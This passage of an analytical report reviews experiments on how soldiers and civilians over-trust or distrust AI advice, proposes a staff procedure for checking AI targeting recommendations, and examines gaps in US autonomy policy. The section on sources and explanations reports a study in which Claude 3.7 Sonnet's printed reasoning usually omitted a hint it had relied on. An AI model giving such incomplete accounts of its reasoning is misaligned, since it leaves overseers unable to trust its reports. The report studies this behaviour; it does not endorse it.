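Skill is another possible explanation. Civilians got 52 per cent of the practice questions right, barely better than guessing, while cadets got 77 per cent. Someone who is guessing has little reason to resist advice. A gap remains after the statistical model adjusts for practice scores, but five questions are a crude measure of skill, so the adjustment may have missed part of the difference in skill.

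The comparison between cadets and civilians was not randomised, because West Point selects its students. The cadets were volunteers who earned a small course bonus, and about 45 per cent of those invited completed the survey. They had much more background in AI than the civilians, but once the statistical model adjusted for the other differences, background in AI did not predict who followed wrong advice. That counts against the idea that knowing more about AI protected the cadets, though general military training might have.

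Defense One's headline, *West Pointers can be trained to better evaluate, appreciate AI, study finds*, therefore goes beyond the evidence. Horowitz was more cautious, telling Defense One that the study suggests such training "could be effective" and that the cadets' training was probably not representative of the military as a whole.

The experiment also left out two situations that matter in a headquarters. It could not test whether people miss what a machine fails to flag, because participants who received no advice could not revise their answers. And it did not involve planning, where there is no known correct answer and, as the Army War College exercises suggested, a machine's draft can anchor a whole team.

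### Nine thousand civilians and a little knowledge

The civilians in the West Point comparison came from a larger experiment with the same aircraft task. In *Bending the Automation Bias Curve*, Horowitz and Kahn (2023) surveyed 9,000 adults, 1,000 in each of nine countries including the United States, China and Russia. They scored each person's background in AI, combining knowledge, familiarity and experience, then measured how often people changed their answers after receiving AI advice.

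People with the least background in AI changed their answers about 20 per cent of the time. The rate rose to 25 per cent among people with somewhat more background, then fell to 16 per cent among those with the most. The rate peaked near the average score for AI background, which was low. Horowitz and Kahn interpret this as a version of the Dunning-Kruger effect, in which people who know a little about a subject overestimate their understanding.

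This is useful evidence that the relationship is not a straight line, but it does not show exactly where overreliance begins, because a changed answer could be a mistake or a correction. Among people who did badly in practice, those with more background in AI made better use of the advice, and their accuracy rose from about 50 per cent to nearly 70. Few people had high scores for AI background, and only 25 of the 9,000 answered both knowledge questions fully. The survey also compared different people at one moment and did not follow them as they learned, so it cannot establish that a short course would move a beginner towards the peak.

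People's confidence in their own ability had a clearer effect. Those who got every practice question wrong changed their answers after AI advice more than 25 per cent of the time, compared with 18 per cent for those who got every question right. But when the advice came from a well-tested human analyst, people followed it about 24 per cent of the time, however well they had done in practice.

### Australian cadets and the labels they ignored

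A 2024 experiment with 81 trainee officers at the Australian Defence Force Academy produced a different result. *Do AI-Enabled Decision-Support Systems Improve Ethical Choices on the Battlefield?*, by Dobos, Boshuijzen-van Burken and colleagues, reports it in the Australian Army Journal. Each trainee watched 12 video clips while playing the gunner of a remote weapon that protected colleagues on a reconnaissance mission. A stranger appeared in each clip, sometimes holding a weapon and sometimes a phone or camera. The trainee could shoot only after positively identifying hostile intent.

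Some clips were unlabelled. The others had boxes and labels like those from computer vision software, and the researchers made some of the labels wrong. The labels made no statistically significant difference to whether the trainees decided correctly.

One likely reason is that participants could see the stranger for themselves. Another is that the researchers had told them the labels might be wrong. Dobos and colleagues also suggest that people prefer their own senses to an unfamiliar tool.

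Ignoring the labels protected trainees from the wrong ones, but it may also have deprived them of help from the correct ones. In the first set of clips, trainees were much less likely to decide correctly when the stranger held a camera instead of a rifle, and in those cases a correct label could have stopped someone from shooting an unarmed person. The experiment detected no effect from the labels, but with only 81 people it could have missed a modest one, so the labels may have helped or harmed somewhat.

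### Israeli personnel who preferred human intelligence

The largest military study, *Black Box Warfare* (Journal of Conflict Resolution, 2026), reports two experiments with a replica of an AI targeting tool. According to its abstract, reprinted in Schneier on Security's *AI for Military Support* (2026), the 2,015 Israeli military personnel who took part showed algorithm aversion (a preference for people over machines), particularly when a strike could cause high collateral damage.

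*The Effect of Military AI on Contemporary Battlefields* (2026) describes a study that Yahli Shereshevsky ran with Ryan Shandler and Michael Gross. Participants approved strikes more readily when the information came from human intelligence officers than from a decision-support system, but more detailed information removed the gap. The researchers found no evidence of automation bias.

The comparison measures whether participants approved a recommendation, not whether the recommendation was right. Refusing a poor recommendation from the machine is good judgement, and the greater trust in people is a problem if the human officer's recommendation is poor. Greater detail may have helped participants judge the target, or only made the recommendation look better supported. To tell these possibilities apart, researchers need to use recommendations they know to be right or wrong. Shereshevsky warns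 that this is a single study with clear limitations.

The result is also hard to reconcile with reports from Gaza. RUSI's *The Israel Defense Forces' Use of AI in Gaza* describes claims that analysts checked some targets for less than a minute. It suggests a mixture of automation bias, fatigue and pressure to approve many targets. Kahn and colleagues think that early reports of reviews lasting only seconds were probably incorrect, and that Israel's use of Lavender reflected the confidence levels its commanders had chosen to accept. An analysis published by Georgia Tech (2026) similarly argues that lax rules of engagement probably mattered more than automation bias.

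These accounts are compatible with the experiment. A person may distrust a machine when deciding alone but still approve its targets quickly when superiors demand a long list by evening. If so, measuring individual bias will not show how a headquarters behaves when ordered to work faster.

### What senior American officers said they would trust

In *AI, trust, and the war room*, Lushenko (2026) studied an older group, officers at the US Army and Naval War Colleges. In October 2023, the officers read descriptions of AI-enabled military technology in a large war. Lushenko randomly varied nine features across the descriptions, including the technology's purpose, precision, degree of human control and effect on casualties. The officers rated their trust in the technology, and Lushenko converted the ratings to a scale from 0 to 1.

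Civilian deaths affected trust the most. The highest level lowered trust by 0.31 compared with the lowest, zero to two deaths. The highest precision raised trust by 0.11 compared with moderate precision. Full autonomy lowered it by 0.09 compared with mixed human and machine control, and international regulation raised it by about the same amount. Whether America's adversaries used the technology made little difference.

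Most of this is not algorithm aversion, because an officer who trusts a weapon less when it kills more civilians is responding to what the weapon does. One officer came closer to aversion, commenting, "I will never fully trust AI, no matter how good it is." Taken literally, this means no record of success would earn the officer's full trust, though the same officer accepted that AI was a big part of the future.

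The survey recorded what officers said, not what they did when given a recommendation. Lushenko also notes that it did not reproduce the lack of sleep and anxiety of a real crisis. Its results help explain which tools officers may resist, but they cannot show whether an officer who expresses caution in a classroom will also check a target when tired and anxious.

### A false warning of nuclear attack

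The strongest sign of overreliance comes from a small experiment with mostly inexperienced people. Tao's *AI-nuclear integration* summarises an undergraduate thesis in which 113 participants faced five imaginary crises between the United States and North Korea. For each crisis, they had one minute and 45 seconds to read 25 warning indicators, estimate the chance of a North Korean nuclear launch and decide whether to strike first.

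Some participants also saw a risk assessment that they believed came from a specially trained AI model. In the first four crises, they learned after each decision whether North Korea had launched. In the fifth, the indicators did not suggest high risk, but the AI gave a 67 per cent chance of attack and recommended a first strike.

Of the participants whose AI had been reliable until then, 11 of 35 (31.4 per cent) launched, compared with 3 of 34 (8.8 per cent) of those without AI. A third group had seen the AI make one obvious mistake during the earlier crises, and 4 of 44 (9.1 per cent) launched. The groups were small, so a few different decisions would have changed these percentages noticeably.

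Seeing one failure seems to have made people examine the evidence again. This is encouraging, but the final crisis involved only a false alarm. People who had seen the failure might also have dismissed a true alarm, replacing too much trust in the machine with too little. Tao also points out that the experiment had no human adviser for comparison. People might have followed a respected general's bad assessment just as readily.

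### Why the results differ

| Experiment | Participants | Decision | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Kahn and colleagues | 236 cadets, 702 civilians | Friendly or hostile aircraft | Cadets followed wrong advice less often |
| Horowitz and Kahn | 9,000 adults | The same | Answer changes peaked at a fairly low level of AI background |
| Dobos and colleagues | 81 trainee officers | Shoot or hold fire | No detectable effect of AI labels |
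| *Black Box Warfare* | 2,015 Israeli personnel | Approve a strike | Preferred human intelligence |
| Lushenko | US war college officers | Rate trust in a technology | Trust fell most with civilian deaths |
| Tao | 113 people, mostly without expertise | Launch a nuclear first strike | Many followed a previously reliable AI |

Part of the disagreement can be explained by what participants could check for themselves. The Australian trainees could see a rifle or a camera on the screen. The civilians identifying aircraft were often close to guessing, and Tao's participants had to weigh 25 indicators in under two minutes. People have more reason to rely on advice when their own evidence is weak or slow to use. The practice scores in Horowitz and Kahn's experiment are consistent with this.

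Participants also differed in how much reason they had to expect mistakes. The Australians received a warning before they began, while Tao's most trusting group had watched the AI succeed four times. This fits a review of earlier research, cited by Kahn and colleagues, which found that people make more automation errors when a system is consistently accurate than when its accuracy varies. A tool that works every day for six months could produce much stronger trust than four successes did in Tao's experiment.

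People sometimes accept machine advice even when the stakes are high. In the Israeli experiments, people saw danger in acting because a strike might kill civilians, so refusing probably felt safer. Tao's participants, by contrast, could fear a nuclear attack if they waited. Officers may therefore be too sceptical of advice to strike a building and too ready to accept advice to shoot down an incoming aircraft, even when their trust in AI is the same.

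Military background may also matter, but these studies cannot separate its effect from that of the task, because no experiment gave Israeli reservists, American colonels and untrained civilians the same decisions with the same tool. The evidence is better for predicting how people respond in particular situations than for claiming that soldiers in general trust machines too much or too little.

### When people accept a chatbot's answer

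Studies of office work and reasoning come closer to how a staff uses a language model. In *Thinking—Fast, Slow, and Artificial* (2026), Steven Shaw and Gideon Nave gave 1,372 people puzzles whose obvious answer was wrong. Participants could consult a chatbot, which the researchers had secretly set to give right or wrong answers. In the first of three experiments, access to the chatbot raised accuracy by 25 percentage points when it was right and lowered it by 15 when it was wrong. People with the chatbot also became more confident, even after errors. Paying people for correct answers and giving them immediate feedback improved performance, but a faulty chatbot still made them less accurate.

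Expertise did not protect management consultants from a similar problem. In *Navigating the Jagged Technological Frontier* (2023), Fabrizio Dell'Acqua and colleagues tested 758 consultants from Boston Consulting Group. On tasks suited to GPT-4, consultants with the model finished about 12 per cent more tasks and worked about 25 per cent faster than those without it. On a business problem designed to mislead the model, consultants who had it were 19 percentage points less likely to reach the right answer than those who did not.

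GPT-4 is long out of date, and current models might solve that business problem easily, but the finding about people has not become outdated in the same way. The consultants were skilled at this kind of work and had the evidence they needed, yet a plausible answer still misled many of them. A staff officer reading a fluent summary of enemy movements is in a similar position, whereas an officer looking directly at an aircraft has a simpler way to check the machine's advice.

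These experiments also show the benefit of accepting good answers. If the chatbot in Shaw and Nave's first experiment had been right nine times in ten, the average gain would have been 21 points (nine-tenths of 25, minus one-tenth of 15). This assumes people would use the chatbot the same way at every level of accuracy, which is unlikely, but it shows how a person can accept answers unchecked and still do better overall.

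### When the machine argues back

A language model can give an answer and then respond well to each of an officer's objections. Hackenburg and colleagues (2026), in *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue*, tested AI against elite debaters and 19 professional canvassers from a British fundraising firm, who had typically held about 10,000 conversations like these. The canvassers shifted people's attitudes by 6.9 percentage points, and the AI shifted them by 5.9 points more. In a separate test, the AI was nearly three times as effective at raising real donations.

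*Benchmarking Political Persuasion Risks Across Frontier Large Language Models* (Chen, Kalla and Le, 2026) reports two experiments with 19,145 people in which language models were more persuasive than standard campaign advertisements. Anthropic's Claude models were the most persuasive of the seven models tested. Changing the model inside a headquarters tool could therefore make the same recommendations harder or easier to resist.

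Labelling a message as AI-generated may not make it less persuasive. Hedrih (2026), in *Slapping an “AI-generated” label on political messages doesn’t stop people from believing*, describes an experiment with more than 1,500 Americans. Messages about public policy shifted their views by almost 10 points whether the label named an AI or a human expert, even though most participants believed the label. An "AI-generated" label on a planning document is unlikely to make its readers more careful by itself.

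Slow, hidden persuasion had much less effect. Velez, Nikolovski and Kalla, in *Eight weeks of stealth AI persuasion has little effect on political views* (November 2026), gave 3,160 people a chatbot that covertly argued against their view of an economic policy whenever the subject came up. After eight weeks, opinion had moved by the equivalent of one percentage point, compared with 21 points after a single openly persuasive conversation.

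This weakens the fear that a chatbot could gradually change officers' beliefs through occasional remarks. It is less relevant to software that leaves out a plan or lists one first, because that can affect a choice without changing any belief. And 21 points from one open conversation is a large effect. An officer who argues with a model about a river crossing may give way because the model is right, or because it always has another reply. The persuasion experiments measured how much opinions changed, but not whether the new opinions were better.

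### How far civilian findings carry over

Of these experiments, only the aircraft task directly compared civilians with future officers. Both groups sometimes followed wrong advice, but the cadets did so less than half as often. Civilian studies are therefore a better guide to which mistakes can happen than to how often officers will make them. A training designer could expect some officers to accept a false summary, but should not use the consultants' 19-point loss to estimate military risk.

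The studies of unchecked answers apply fairly well to reading reports and drafting plans, because the mental work is similar. Military staffs have some protections that the participants lacked, such as colleagues who can object and a commander who can demand the original report. They also face fatigue, rank and deadlines, which could make objecting harder. No one has measured whether these protections outweigh those pressures in a headquarters that uses current AI.

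Political persuasion is further from military work. A person with no strong view on whether colleges should pay athletes loses little by changing it after a chat. An intelligence officer who has spent months studying a town, and will have to defend an assessment of it to others, should be harder to persuade about that town. The same officer may be no harder to persuade than anyone else when the model argues about fuel consumption or the law.

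### The case for following the machine more often

Most military discussion of these errors concentrates on excessive trust. But if a tool is more accurate than the people using it, rejecting its good recommendations can, over time, do more harm than the tool's own mistakes. People notice a machine's fatal error more easily than a death that its rejected advice would have prevented. Kahn and colleagues cite the USS Vincennes, which shot down an airliner, as an example of such preventable deaths, because by their account the ship's system had correctly identified the plane as civilian.

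Microsoft reported in *Building Medical Superintelligence* (October 2026) on a study published in Science in which its AI system and generalist physicians worked through simulated cases by asking questions and ordering tests. On very hard cases from the New England Journal of Medicine, the AI was right 83 per cent of the time and physicians with reference materials were right 36 per cent of the time. On more typical emergency cases, the figures were 80 and 47 per cent.

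Suppose that a physician and the AI each see 100 of those typical cases, and that their mistakes are unrelated. The results would look roughly like this:

| | AI right | AI wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Physician right | 38 | 9 |
| Physician wrong | 42 | 11 |

A physician who always followed the AI would lose 9 correct diagnoses and gain 42. Among the cases where only one of them was right, a physician who picked ten at random and overruled the AI would be wrong about eight times. Overruling the AI would help only when something specific made the case different, such as a symptom the physician had seen and the AI had not. Overruling it because of a general feeling that machines lack judgement would make the results worse.

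The table's numbers are illustrative, because doctors and machines probably find many of the same cases difficult. The study's figures also compare the AI with physicians who did not have its advice. But the gap is large enough that always trusting the physician when the two disagree would be very hard to defend for cases like these.

Similar gaps may exist in some military work. In the Air Force's third DASH experiment, the best AI tool produced viable plans about twice as often as people did. The experiment's conditions leave it uncertain whether this would hold in operations. If it did, an officer who routinely replaced the tool's plans with their own would often replace a viable plan with one that wasn't.

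Better tools can also save lives while making their users less watchful. If a classifier mislabels 20 of every 100 vehicles and its operators catch half of the mistakes, ten wrong labels get through. If a new classifier mislabels only two, but the operators trust it so much that they catch neither, only two get through, even though automation bias has become worse.

That argument depends on knowing how often the tool is right where it is being used. Doctors usually learn a patient's diagnosis eventually, but officers may never learn who was inside a building they destroyed. An enemy can also change its vehicles or plant decoys, so a tool that was accurate yesterday may not be accurate today. Officers therefore have more reason to defer to a tool that forecasts demand for spare parts, where results come back every week, than to one that identifies the occupants of a house.

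The harm each kind of mistake would do also matters. If a missile will arrive in 40 seconds, waiting for a second source may be the most dangerous choice, and it could be right to act immediately on the advice of a tool that is correct 95 times in 100. The same accuracy would be a poor reason to bomb a fixed building, such as the school at Minab, that analysts could examine for another hour.

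## A working procedure for commanders and staffs

A tired officer shouldn't have to work out from scratch how much to check each recommendation. A headquarters can settle much of that beforehand with a procedure. The eight-step procedure in the table combines advice from military researchers with measures that experimenters have tested one or two at a time, mostly on civilians. Nobody appears to have tested all eight steps together in a headquarters.

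| Step | In the river-crossing headquarters | Sign that it has become a formality |
|---|---|---|
| Decide whether the tool suits the task | The staff uses software to calculate travel times, but not to settle whether the enemy will retreat | The list of approved uses stays the same after a software update or a move to new ground |
| Write a human estimate | The intelligence officer writes "300 to 600 defenders, fairly sure" before opening the machine's figure | Estimates have later time stamps than the machine's answers, or always match them |
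| Ask for sources and dates | The symbol in the orchard leads back to one drone clip from 05:40 | "Multiple sources" counts as an answer |
| Ask what is missing | The staff lists the ground that no sensor has covered since yesterday | The answer is always "nothing significant" |
| Obtain a rival plan | Two officers who have not seen the machine's plan draft another | The rival differs only in detail and never wins |
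| Record disagreement | The engineer's doubt about the ford goes on the page that the commander signs | Months pass without an entry |
| Decide | The commander picks a plan, writes one sentence of reasons and names what would stop it | Approvals take seconds and nobody ever refuses |
| Check the result | A patrol finds out what was in the orchard | Reports count destroyed targets without establishing what they were |

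A staff that notices one of the signs in the last column should repair the step or drop it, because a check that nobody really makes still reassures the commander.

### Matching the tool to the task

CSET's framework for judging a system's limits covers the system's purpose, its data and how people work with it. A flexible tool with no defined purpose is prone to misuse. CSET also separates predictions that rest on physical laws from predictions about people. Software can calculate how long a column of trucks needs to reach a ford, but no amount of data can remove the uncertainty about whether the enemy will defend it.

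Good data are scarce because there have been few wars to learn from, commanders struggle to get accurate figures even about their own forces, and enemies try to distort the rest. On the human side, CSET treats the person and the machine as a single system. An analyst who uses a tool well when rested may use it badly at four in the morning, and an organisation may give a decision too little time or too few people because the software makes the decision look easy.

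In *From Reliability to Fit*, C. Anthony Pfaff (2026) of the US Army War College develops the idea of a single system much further. He argues that accuracy scores work reasonably well for software that identifies tanks, because someone can go and check whether a tank is there. They are much less useful for software that writes plans, because a failed plan may have been the best one available, and a successful plan may have relied on a coincidence in the data. Pfaff borrows a distinction from the economists John Kay and Mervyn King, who call problems with a right answer "puzzles" and problems without one "mysteries".

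For mysteries, Pfaff proposes judging "cognitive fit", meaning how well the arrangement of people, software, data and routines suits the situation. Representational fit is good when the arrangement detects what matters and presents it clearly without overloading anyone. Inferential fit is good when it produces plausible explanations that suit the context. Adaptive fit is good when people use feedback to revise those explanations and make better decisions next time. Staffs would assess all three in every planning cycle and watch for drift.

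Pfaff (2026), in *Fighting with Data*, gives a hypothetical example. Sensors find armoured vehicles in a valley, too spread out for a defence and too irregular for an attack, and software flags the pattern as unusual. Soldiers suspect a feint, or an escort for something valuable such as air defence. They set the software to look for radio signals and supply trucks that would support either explanation. A vehicle-recognition score would show almost nothing about how well this headquarters develops and tests such explanations.

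Fit is a useful idea, but it is harder to test than accuracy, and a staff could describe almost any outcome as adaptation. Pfaff compares a good-enough system to a predator, which doesn't need to catch everything it chases. But a mistaken strike can kill a family, which is far worse than a missed meal. Pfaff offers fit as a complement to measures of reliability, and a headquarters needs both for strikes.

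Good evidence suggests that matching the tool to the task matters. GPT-4 improved the Boston consultants' performance on suitable tasks but worsened it on the misleading one. *When Combinations of Humans and AI Are Useful* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2024) pooled 106 experiments and found that people working with AI did worse, on average, than whichever of the two was better alone. Combining them tended to help where people were better than the AI and to hurt where the AI was better.

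For some tasks, adding a human reviewer lowers the quality of the result. Lauren Kahn, who also led the West Point study, gives the example of an F/A-18 launched by catapult from an aircraft carrier. The pilot monitors the launch and remains responsible for it, but keeps both hands off the stick because the flight computer sets the angle and manual correction makes a crash more likely. In *The Myth of the Human-in-the-Loop and the Reality of Cognitive Offloading*, Kahn (2025) concludes that putting a person in front of a machine is no safeguard by itself and can overload people already under stress. However, engineers have solved the problem of a catapult launch thousands of times, which is not true of a river crossing that an enemy is trying to prevent.

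This step takes experts hours or days, but they can do most of it before an operation, when there is more time. CSET recommends that commanders set the time, place and circumstances in which a unit may use a tool, and that units renew their certification regularly.

### Writing the estimate first

An officer who has seen a machine's figure of 400 defenders cannot then make an estimate that is free of it. *To Trust or to Think* (Buçinca, Malaya and Gajos, 2021) tested ways to limit this kind of influence with 199 people choosing substitute ingredients to cut the carbohydrates in meals. Some had to decide before they saw the AI's suggestion, some had to wait for it, and some had to click to get it. These designs reduced overreliance compared with showing the suggestion and an explanation. People who enjoy hard thinking benefited more than people who don't, and participants gave the worst ratings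 to the designs that reduced overreliance most. An armed force that chooses software by asking its users which screen they prefer could therefore easily buy one that does less to prevent overreliance.

Writing down a judgment before seeing the AI's can also make people reject good advice. In *Who Goes First?* (Fogliato et al., 2022), 19 veterinary radiologists read X-rays with an AI tool. Those who recorded a provisional answer first agreed with the AI less often, whether it was right or wrong, and when they disagreed with it they were less likely to want a colleague's opinion. Recording an answer did not make them slower. The study is small, but the pattern is believable, since people dislike abandoning an answer they have written down.

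The step is therefore most useful where the tool is about as good as the staff, or where nobody knows how good it is. If a tool forecasts demand for spare parts far better than any supply officer, making the officer guess first will mostly produce bad corrections to the forecast. An estimate given as a range with a level of confidence, such as "300 to 600, fairly sure", is also easier to revise than a single number.

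When software such as Maven has already filled in a headquarters' map, an estimate that an officer makes from that map is not independent of the software. At least one person has to work from the original reports to make an independent estimate, and that person may be hard to spare on a busy night.

### Sources, dates and explanations

Finding the source and date behind a symbol takes a minute if the software links the symbol to the original report, but can take an hour if it doesn't. This check reveals copied evidence, and at Minab it would have shown reviewers that the information about the building was years old.

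Officers will also ask the software for its reasons, but the evidence on whether explanations help is discouraging. In *Does the Whole Exceed its Parts?*, Bansal and colleagues (2021) gave people AI advice on judging the tone of reviews and answering law-school entrance questions. Explanations made people more likely to accept the AI's answer whether or not it was correct. Vaccaro and colleagues found no significant benefit from explanations across the experiments they pooled. CSET warns that language models can fabricate justifications and make users more willing to accept wrong recommendations.

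Explanations do help in some conditions. *Explanations Can Reduce Overreliance on AI Systems During Decision-Making* (Vasconcelos et al., 2023) reports five studies in which 731 people solved mazes with an AI's help. Overreliance fell when the explanation made the answer much easier to check, for example by marking a route that a person could trace through a hard maze. A link to the drone clip is useful in this way, but a fluent paragraph on why the orchard suits an anti-tank company doesn't help the reader check whether the company is there.

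The reasoning that some models print before their answers has a similar weakness. In 2025, researchers at Anthropic slipped hints into questions and found that when Claude 3.7 Sonnet used a hint, its printed reasoning mentioned it only about a quarter of the time. Newer models may disclose more, but a staff should still treat printed reasoning as a lead to follow up.

*Automation Bias* (Goddard, Roudsari and Wyatt, 2012), a review of 74 studies that drew heavily on medicine, identified other measures that might help, including training, stressing that the user is accountable, updating the confidence levels attached to advice, changing where advice appears on the screen, and giving information instead of a recommendation. Military designers could easily try the last of these by showing the images and dates first and the proposed target only when the officer asks for it. The review predates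 language models, and a measure that worked for drug alerts may not work for a chatbot that can respond to the user's questions.

### What is missing, and a rival plan

People rarely notice what is missing from a screen, so someone has to look for it deliberately. The staff can list the areas nobody has observed, the databases that do not feed the map and the people who have not spoken. It is also worth taking a few seconds to ask the model what it left out, though its answer may omit the same thing.

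The evidence for this step is indirect. When Jensen and colleagues added "none of the above" to a list of nuclear policies, models often proposed something new, and chat groups studied by Córdova and colleagues made better choices when an AI facilitator prompted quiet members. Neither experiment tested a staff looking for gaps in a map. Because a staff could list unknowns indefinitely, a workable limit is to look only for facts that would change the decision. For example, the staff would investigate an unmapped stretch of the far bank and leave an unmapped farm ten kilometres behind the brigade for later.

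A rival plan tests assumptions that questioning the machine's plan does not. It should change at least one of them, for instance by scheduling the crossing for Thursday instead of Tuesday. The officers writing it should not see the machine's plan beforehand. If they use AI, they should give it a different starting point, since asking the same model again may produce the first plan in new words. It also helps to show the weight given to each criterion when scoring both plans.

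*Devil's Advocate versus Authentic Dissent* (Nemeth, Brown and Rogers, 2001) found that groups generated more original ideas when one person truly disagreed than when one person played the part. If the chief of staff tells an officer to "argue the other side" for five minutes, that officer is probably a weak substitute for two officers who believe in their plan.

This step takes the most staff time of any before the decision. A second plan can take a brigade staff hours, and a staff that splits its effort may end up with two poor plans. When time is very short, the staff can at least write one paragraph describing a different plan and why they rejected it.

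### Disagreement and decision

Recording disagreement takes only a minute of typing, but it sometimes requires a good deal of courage. Skitka, Mosier and Burdick (2000), in *Accountability and Automation Bias*, found that people using an automated aid made fewer errors when they knew they would have to answer for their overall performance or the accuracy of their decisions. A headquarters that mainly counts targets per day holds its people accountable for volume instead.

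The record also has to reach the person who decides. The analyst at Minab wrote the problem down, but in a tool that did not feed into the targeting database. CSET suggests that units appoint a "responsible AI officer", similar to a safety officer, to document mistakes and report them upwards. That would help units spot patterns over weeks. When a target is awaiting a decision, the objection needs to be on the page in front of the commander, with the name, or at least the job, of the person who raised it.

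The commander then decides and gives a reason, which can be a single sentence. "Ford at night, because the bridge route endangers the town" lets another officer object if the town turns out to be empty. Naming a condition for stopping, such as a rise in the river, gives subordinates permission to halt. *AI Decision Support Systems*, a memo by Rosen and Anderson-Samways for the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy, calls for a specific person in the chain of command to be accountable for each engagement in which AI generated the target or recommended force. This would make it harder for everyone to assume that someone else had checked. It could also leave one officer to take the blame for a decision shaped by many people and an AI system.

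Officers are most likely to grow careless at the approval step. Pfaff, following work by John Zerilli and colleagues, argues that AI can be most dangerous when it is most reliable, because people stop paying attention. After 300 correct recommendations, an officer who checks the next one expects to find no error, and will nearly always be right. A much better tool can still do less harm overall, even if officers check it less carefully.

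### Checking what happened

A headquarters cannot tell whether its trust in a tool is justified if it never learns how its decisions turned out. In Tao's account of the imaginary nuclear crises, people who had seen the AI fail once were much less likely to follow its false alarm. An armed force shouldn't have to wait for a disaster to see its AI fail. But checking how decisions turned out means sending a drone, a patrol or an analyst back to a place that no longer matters to the battle, and commanders will be reluctant to spare them.

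Two habits make the results misleading. Staffs tend to check only the advice they followed, so they seldom find out when they rejected good advice. If the tool flagged a building as a depot and the commander refused to strike it, the staff should still try to learn what was inside. Staffs also tend to judge a decision by its outcome. A bad plan can succeed by luck, so reviewers should write down what the staff knew at the time and whether the choice was sensible before they look at the result.

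CSET wants units to document both system flaws and user mistakes, and to share performance data with the specialists who test the software. For each tool, units could keep a simple log of the task, the tool's advice, the human estimate, the decision and what people later found. That would be enough to show which of the other steps are worth the effort.

### What 1,000 targets a day would need

Suppose a headquarters receives 1,000 proposed targets in a day, roughly the number that US forces struck on the first day of the war with Iran. If a proper review takes 20 minutes, reviewing them all would take about 333 hours. That would occupy about 42 people on eight-hour shifts, with no breaks and only one person reviewing each target.

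The 20-person cell that the XVIII Airborne Corps became known for could not do this for 1,000 targets a day. Twenty people on eight-hour shifts have 160 hours between them, which allows 9.6 minutes of one person's time per target if they do nothing else.

At two minutes each, the same list takes 33 hours, which five people can manage. In that time a reviewer can read the record and notice an old date, but can't also compare old and new images, search for the address online and ask another agency what the building is for. Because almost everything the reviewer sees comes from the record, they will catch a gap or a contradiction in the file but will usually pass a file that is complete and consistent but wrong.

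Reviewers would not catch every error with more time either. Wolfe, Horowitz and Kenner (2005), in *Rare Items Often Missed in Visual Searches*, had people look for tools in cluttered images, much as airport staff look for weapons in bags. They missed 7 per cent of the tools when half of the images contained one, and 30 per cent when only one image in a hundred did. If 10 of the 1,000 targets were wrong and reviewers missed 30 per cent of them, 3 would get through. Reading a target file is a different task, so the real figure could be higher or lower, but people are poor at spotting rare errors.

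### The case for speed

Advocates of speed can fairly reply to this arithmetic that delay also kills people. Suppose software identifies a target as a missile launcher, with a 5 per cent chance of being wrong. A 20-minute review would catch half of such mistakes, and a mistaken strike would kill ten people. The review would then save 0.05 × 0.5 × 10 = 0.25 lives on average. But if there is a 20 per cent chance that the launcher will fire during those 20 minutes and kill five people, waiting would lose 0.2 × 5 = 1 life on average. On these invented numbers, the commander should not wait. The review would save more lives than it lost only if the chance of firing were below 5 per cent.

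For a fixed building that threatens nobody in the next hour, the review still saves 0.25 lives and the delay does almost no harm. The sums leave out much, including the legal duty to verify targets, which applies even when the average favours striking. But they show that checking every target for 20 minutes and checking every target for two are both poor rules.

Delay also has wider drawbacks. CSIS's *Defining Autonomy*, which argues for much faster adoption of military AI, says that "indefinite caution is not a neutral posture", because Russia learns from every engagement in Ukraine. It calls for the United States to gain experience in exercises and to analyze each mission systematically afterward. Under that proposal, forces could adopt AI quickly and still check it, as long as they actually do the analysis.

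A headquarters can also give riskier targets more review time. Suppose it gives an hour to each of the 200 riskiest targets and two minutes to each of the other 800. That takes 227 hours, or 29 people, fewer than the 42 needed to give every target 20 minutes. To check whether the sorting works, it could add a full hour for 40 of the 800, picked at random, which would bring the total to 267 hours and 34 people.

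If the headquarters sorts targets by their database labels, a school listed as a naval facility goes into the two-minute pile. It would do better to sort by facts that remain useful when the label is wrong, such as whether the site is fixed, how long ago anyone confirmed its use and how close it is to homes. Under a rule that gave an hour of review to every fixed site whose use had not been confirmed in the past year, the Minab school would have received an hour. So might several hundred other sites on a list built from old files, and the headquarters would then have to find more reviewers, spread the strikes over more days or knowingly accept the risk.

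The calculations support the advocates of speed in the case of the launcher, but for a long list at two minutes per item, they support the witnesses in Oliverio's report, who told Congress that human approval may not be enough.

### The gap in Directive 3000.09

The procedure would be voluntary for most American headquarters. Rosen and Anderson-Samways point out that Directive 3000.09, the Pentagon's main policy on military autonomy, covers weapons but not decision-support systems that generate targets or rank plans. They think the omission rests on a mistaken belief that such systems leave human judgement intact because a person still authorises the strike.

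The text supports them. The Department of Defense's *Autonomy in Weapon Systems* (2023), the latest published version, excludes "autonomous or semi-autonomous systems that are not weapon systems". The weapons it covers must allow "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force", pass realistic tests against an adaptive enemy, and use data sources that the relevant personnel can audit. The directive imposes none of these requirements on a platform that recommends a building as a target to an officer, even if the officer approves in two seconds. The laws of war and the Pentagon's 2020 ethical principles for AI still apply to the platform. Those principles call for explicit, well-defined uses, but they are much less specific than the directive.

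Reclassifying Maven as a weapon would fill only part of the gap. The directive exempts semi-autonomous weapons from its senior review, in which top officials must approve a system before development and again before fielding. Targeting software with a human approver would probably be exempt too, so it would be subject to the testing and interface rules but not the review.

The policy may change soon. In the White House's *National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-11* (2026), signed on 5 June, President Trump ordered the Pentagon to update the directive within 90 days and review it every year. The deadline passed on 3 September, and no report of a new version had appeared by early December. As far as the public record shows, the gap remains, although the Pentagon could have updated the directive without announcing it. DefenseScoop's *Lawmaker questions Pentagon's plan to revise autonomous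 weapons policy* (2026) notes that the department has disclosed little about how it applies the existing directive.

Trump's order does not specifically require the update to cover decision support. It aims for faster adoption, with fewer "unnecessary barriers to rapid deployment". It also called for a separate policy on governing AI in national security systems, which could cover tools like Maven even if the update does not. In a letter to the Pentagon that month, Senator Gallego (2026) asked how the revised directive would prevent friendly fire, including incidents that result from targeting recommendations, and questioned whether 90 days allowed enough analysis.

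CSIS wants the new directive to cover software that selects targets and directs force, as well as the drone or missile itself. But its proposed definition applies only to systems that can select and engage targets "without further intervention by a human operator", so it would exclude a system that proposes 1,000 targets for a person to approve. For such systems, Rosen and Anderson-Samways want the directive to require careful human review of every AI-generated target at each stage of targeting, logs that auditors can read, and legal reviews of the systems themselves.

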